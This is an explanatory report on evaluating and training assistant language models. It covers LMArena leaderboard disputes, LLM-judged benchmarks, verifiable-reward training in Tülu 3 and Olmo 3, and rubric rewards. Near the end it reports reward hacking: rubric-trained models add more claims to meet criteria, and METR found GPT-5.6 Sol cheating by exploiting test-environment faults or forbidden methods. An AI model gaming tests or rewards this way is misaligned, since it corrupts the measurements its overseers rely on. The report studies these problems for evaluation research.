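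Picking the best of many scores favours luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. The margins are about 20 points either way, so they do overlap, and a 17-point gap is what one would expect from chance. The experiment therefore reveals no fault in the scoring, but it shows that a difference of a few places means little.

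The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced gains of up to about 100 points, but LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation of the effect of luck alone gives a figure closer to LMArena's. On average, the highest of 27 scores for equally good models will be about two standard errors above their true score. With the margins in Cohere's test, that is about 21 points, or an expected win rate of 53% against an equally good model, and more votes would reduce it. But the variants a company tests are not equally good at pleasing voters. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and more votes will not remove whatever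 part of that gap is real. LMArena considers such testing a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is true if the Arena's voters want what other users want, but otherwise the company has selected a model for the voters' particular tastes.

The Arena also provides training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. To see how much the data helps, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures and had GPT-4o compare its answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

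| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena correctly replies that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and that the result is not direct evidence about human votes. Training on the kinds of question people ask is also not cheating. Still, the win rate doubled while exam knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly, so anyone who chose data by Arena-Hard alone would greatly overrate the improvement. The Arena's users also don't represent the general public. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

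LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It promised to state this rule explicitly and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Evaluations in use in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2.0, although Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* gives December 2024 as the date of its last official leaderboard. Lee, Lee and Chang used it in 2026 to show the benefit of rewriting unclear instructions, and Awuni and colleagues took their prompts from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WildBench, a set of requests from real users. These are the main known problems with the common tests of open-ended answers:

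| Evaluation | Who judges | Known problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | An LLM, with length correction | Simple one-turn instructions; a reference model from 2023; remaining sensitivity to length |
| MT-Bench | An LLM, scoring 80 conversations | Could separate only 22.6% of pairs of leading models with confidence in 2024 |
| Arena-Hard | An LLM, on 500 difficult requests | Large gains from training on Arena data |
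| WildBench | An LLM, with a length penalty | Unclear how well the penalty resists optimisation |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | Taste for style; private testing; unrepresentative users |

Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name, because researchers replace the judge as newer models come out. The reference model also matters, because the test can no longer distinguish between strong models as their win rates against it approach 100%. In 2024, GPT-4o was already beating AlpacaEval's reference model 57.5% of the time after length correction.

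AlpacaEval's developers recommend it for quick comparisons during development but advise against using it to decide whether to release a model. Its judge tends to give more weight to style than to facts, and the test does not measure whether a model could cause harm.

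## Do checkable answers and written rubrics give a better definition of "good"?

When a program can check whether an answer is right, a developer doesn't need a judge that favors certain styles. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model answers a question, a program checks the result, and training makes passing answers more likely. For requests that no program can check, some developers use an LLM to grade each answer against a written list of criteria, called a *rubric*. Both methods require someone to decide in advance what a good answer must do, and that person can still leave out something that matters.

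### Rewarding only what passes

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept the usual reinforcement learning objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For school maths problems, their program compares the last number in the answer with the known solution. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. Other developers also check code by running it against tests.

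Take an invented problem. A baker fills 12 boxes with 6 buns each and has 9 buns left over, so how many buns were there? The correct answer is 81. Suppose the model tries eight times and three attempts end in 81. In the version that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used for *Olmo 3*, each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, and its *advantage* is that reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

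The average is 0.375, so the three correct attempts have an advantage of 0.625 and the other five have −0.375. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely, although nobody has written a solution for the model to imitate.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed problems from their smaller model's training data if it already solved them more than five times in eight. A well-written problem with a correct answer can be useless for training one model but valuable for another.

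One of the successful attempts might contain the steps 12 × 6 = 62 and 62 + 9 = 81. The two mistakes cancel out, so the attempt earns the full reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that checking a final answer provides no information about the reasoning behind it. Such luck is rare when the answer can be any number, but a guess on a multiple-choice question with four options passes a quarter of the time.

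For much of their coding data, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write both a solution and the tests for each problem. They kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, then deleted the tests the solution had failed. This removes many faulty tests, but if the solution has a bug, this may also remove the test that exposed it.

### What each stage added to Tülu 3

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both come from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data and the scores after each stage. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts for demonstrations, then about 354,000 preference pairs, mostly labelled by a model, and finally 29,946 checkable tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

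| Test | After demonstrations | After preference pairs | After checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (exact requirements) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

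Training on preference pairs raised the average by 4.1 points, and the last stage, training on checkable tasks, raised it by 0.4. As expected, the last stage helped mostly on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, because its tasks came from the training sets of the first two and the types of requirement that IFEval checks. It did not change the average at 70 billion parameters, but at 405 billion it raised the average by 1.1 points and the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3.

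Lambert and colleagues also found over-optimisation, even though their reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program can mark every sum correctly and still be a poor proxy for a good assistant. Some runs of the small model, for example, reached 89.4 on GSM8K but got worse at other tasks. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model usually lowered the average score.

### The same answers, used in two ways

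The Olmo 3 Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. The 7-billion-parameter version learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts.

Ettinger and colleagues built those pairs without having anyone judge the answers. They took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model, and assumed that the first was better. When they used the preferred answers as further demonstrations for a development version of the model, its average on ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same version on the pairs with DPO instead raised its average to 72.9. They suggest that the preferred answers were worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, but that the model could still learn how to improve from the contrast with much worse answers.

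They also left out one stage at a time, which the Tülu 3 scores above do not do:

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Demonstrations, pairs | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Demonstrations, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| All three | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

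Adding the pairs raised the average by 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and by 2.2 with it, so the model seems to have learned mostly different things from the two stages. Each row is a single run, so differences of about a point on one test may be chance.

About a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage were general conversation without checkable answers, and an LLM judge scored each answer to these between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues found that training only on exact requirements raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score, while training on the mixture of prompts maintained both.

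Longer training brought the conflict back. When the 32-billion-parameter model's run was extended from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on IFBench, another test of exact requirements, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. But its score on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM to judge ordinary answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The scores alone don't show whether the change is an improvement.

### Recipes in 2026

Newer recipes use many more kinds of task. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on 37 reinforcement learning datasets in 21 environments, including formal proofs and software tool use. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), combines checkable tasks and human-preference training in one stage and sends each answer to the appropriate checker or reward model.

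*Rufus-Air* (2026) separates the two and uses the reward model last, reversing the order in Tülu 3. Its developers reasoned that a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, so the model should train against it as briefly as possible. They also excluded prompts with complicated requirements from that stage, because the reward model was unreliable at checking whether an answer met them.

Most recipes train on a mixture of datasets, so they seldom show what each one contributes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tested five expert-built datasets one at a time. Training on single requests with complex constraints raised the model's score on a test of long conversations by 8.3 points. Training on tool use made the model more likely to look for information before acting. On one set of office tasks, it never opened the inbox or the messaging app in 41.2% of tasks,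 down from 74.3% before training.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Most of what people ask an assistant has no answer that a program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each instruction its own list of criteria. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when a judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

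One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria: applying the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Three important criteria cover the working, the patient's data and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit. An optional one covers interpreting a test result, and a pitfall covers the danger of correcting too fast. In training, each essential criterion had a weight of 1, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, though a doctor would probably give it a much lower mark.

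Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when they showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge treat a wrong dose as decisive. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
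| Expert answers as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubrics clearly beat a plain rating, but much of the improvement came from telling the judge what a good answer looked like. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which favours a model trained that way. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't give this advantage, rubric training beat plain ratings by only a relative 7%. None of these comparisons included a reward model trained on preference pairs.

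### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote HealthBench's roughly 48,000 criteria, but OpenAI's models wrote most of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used for training. The 1.1-point gap between human-written and model-written rubrics is too small to show which is better, since what appears to be the same model-written set-up scored 37.2% in another of their experiments. The models wrote rubrics that worked about as well as people's when they had a reference answer, and worse when they didn't, so they still relied on someone else's knowledge of the right answer.

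Expert rubrics, like expert labels, are expensive. If an expert charges $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write each rubric, rubrics for 3,500 instructions would cost $175,000. Unlike a preference label, a rubric can be reused for every new answer to its instruction, but a judge has to apply it each time. With 16 attempts at each of 20,000 prompts, about the size of the study's main medical dataset, one pass through the data requires 320,000 judgements.

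*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective criteria that each cover a single point, on the grounds that rewarding a bad answer often does more harm in training than failing to reward a good one.

### What a rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong judges to compare a model before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original when they didn't. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The rubric-based judge favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric favoured the original on 78.4%. Ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell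 by 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include. A model can meet more of those criteria by making more claims, and it loses little if some of the extra claims are false or irrelevant. Judges without a rubric are also biased, but they usually favor longer answers, which makes their verdict against the longer answers here more convincing.

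Developers can add criteria for what an answer should avoid, but they have to anticipate the faults. Gunjal and colleagues found in one experiment that removing such criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score, and they suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a separate penalty that reduces the reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, by up to 0.5 at 8,192. This limits extreme length but adds no penalty for a false claim in a short answer.

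### When a pass should not count

Even when a program can check the result, people have to decide which ways of getting it are acceptable. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

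METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

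A developer who uses similar tasks for training has to make the same choice when writing the reward. If every pass earns the reward, reinforcement learning will make successful cheating more common. METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure avoids that incentive only when somebody detects the cheating.
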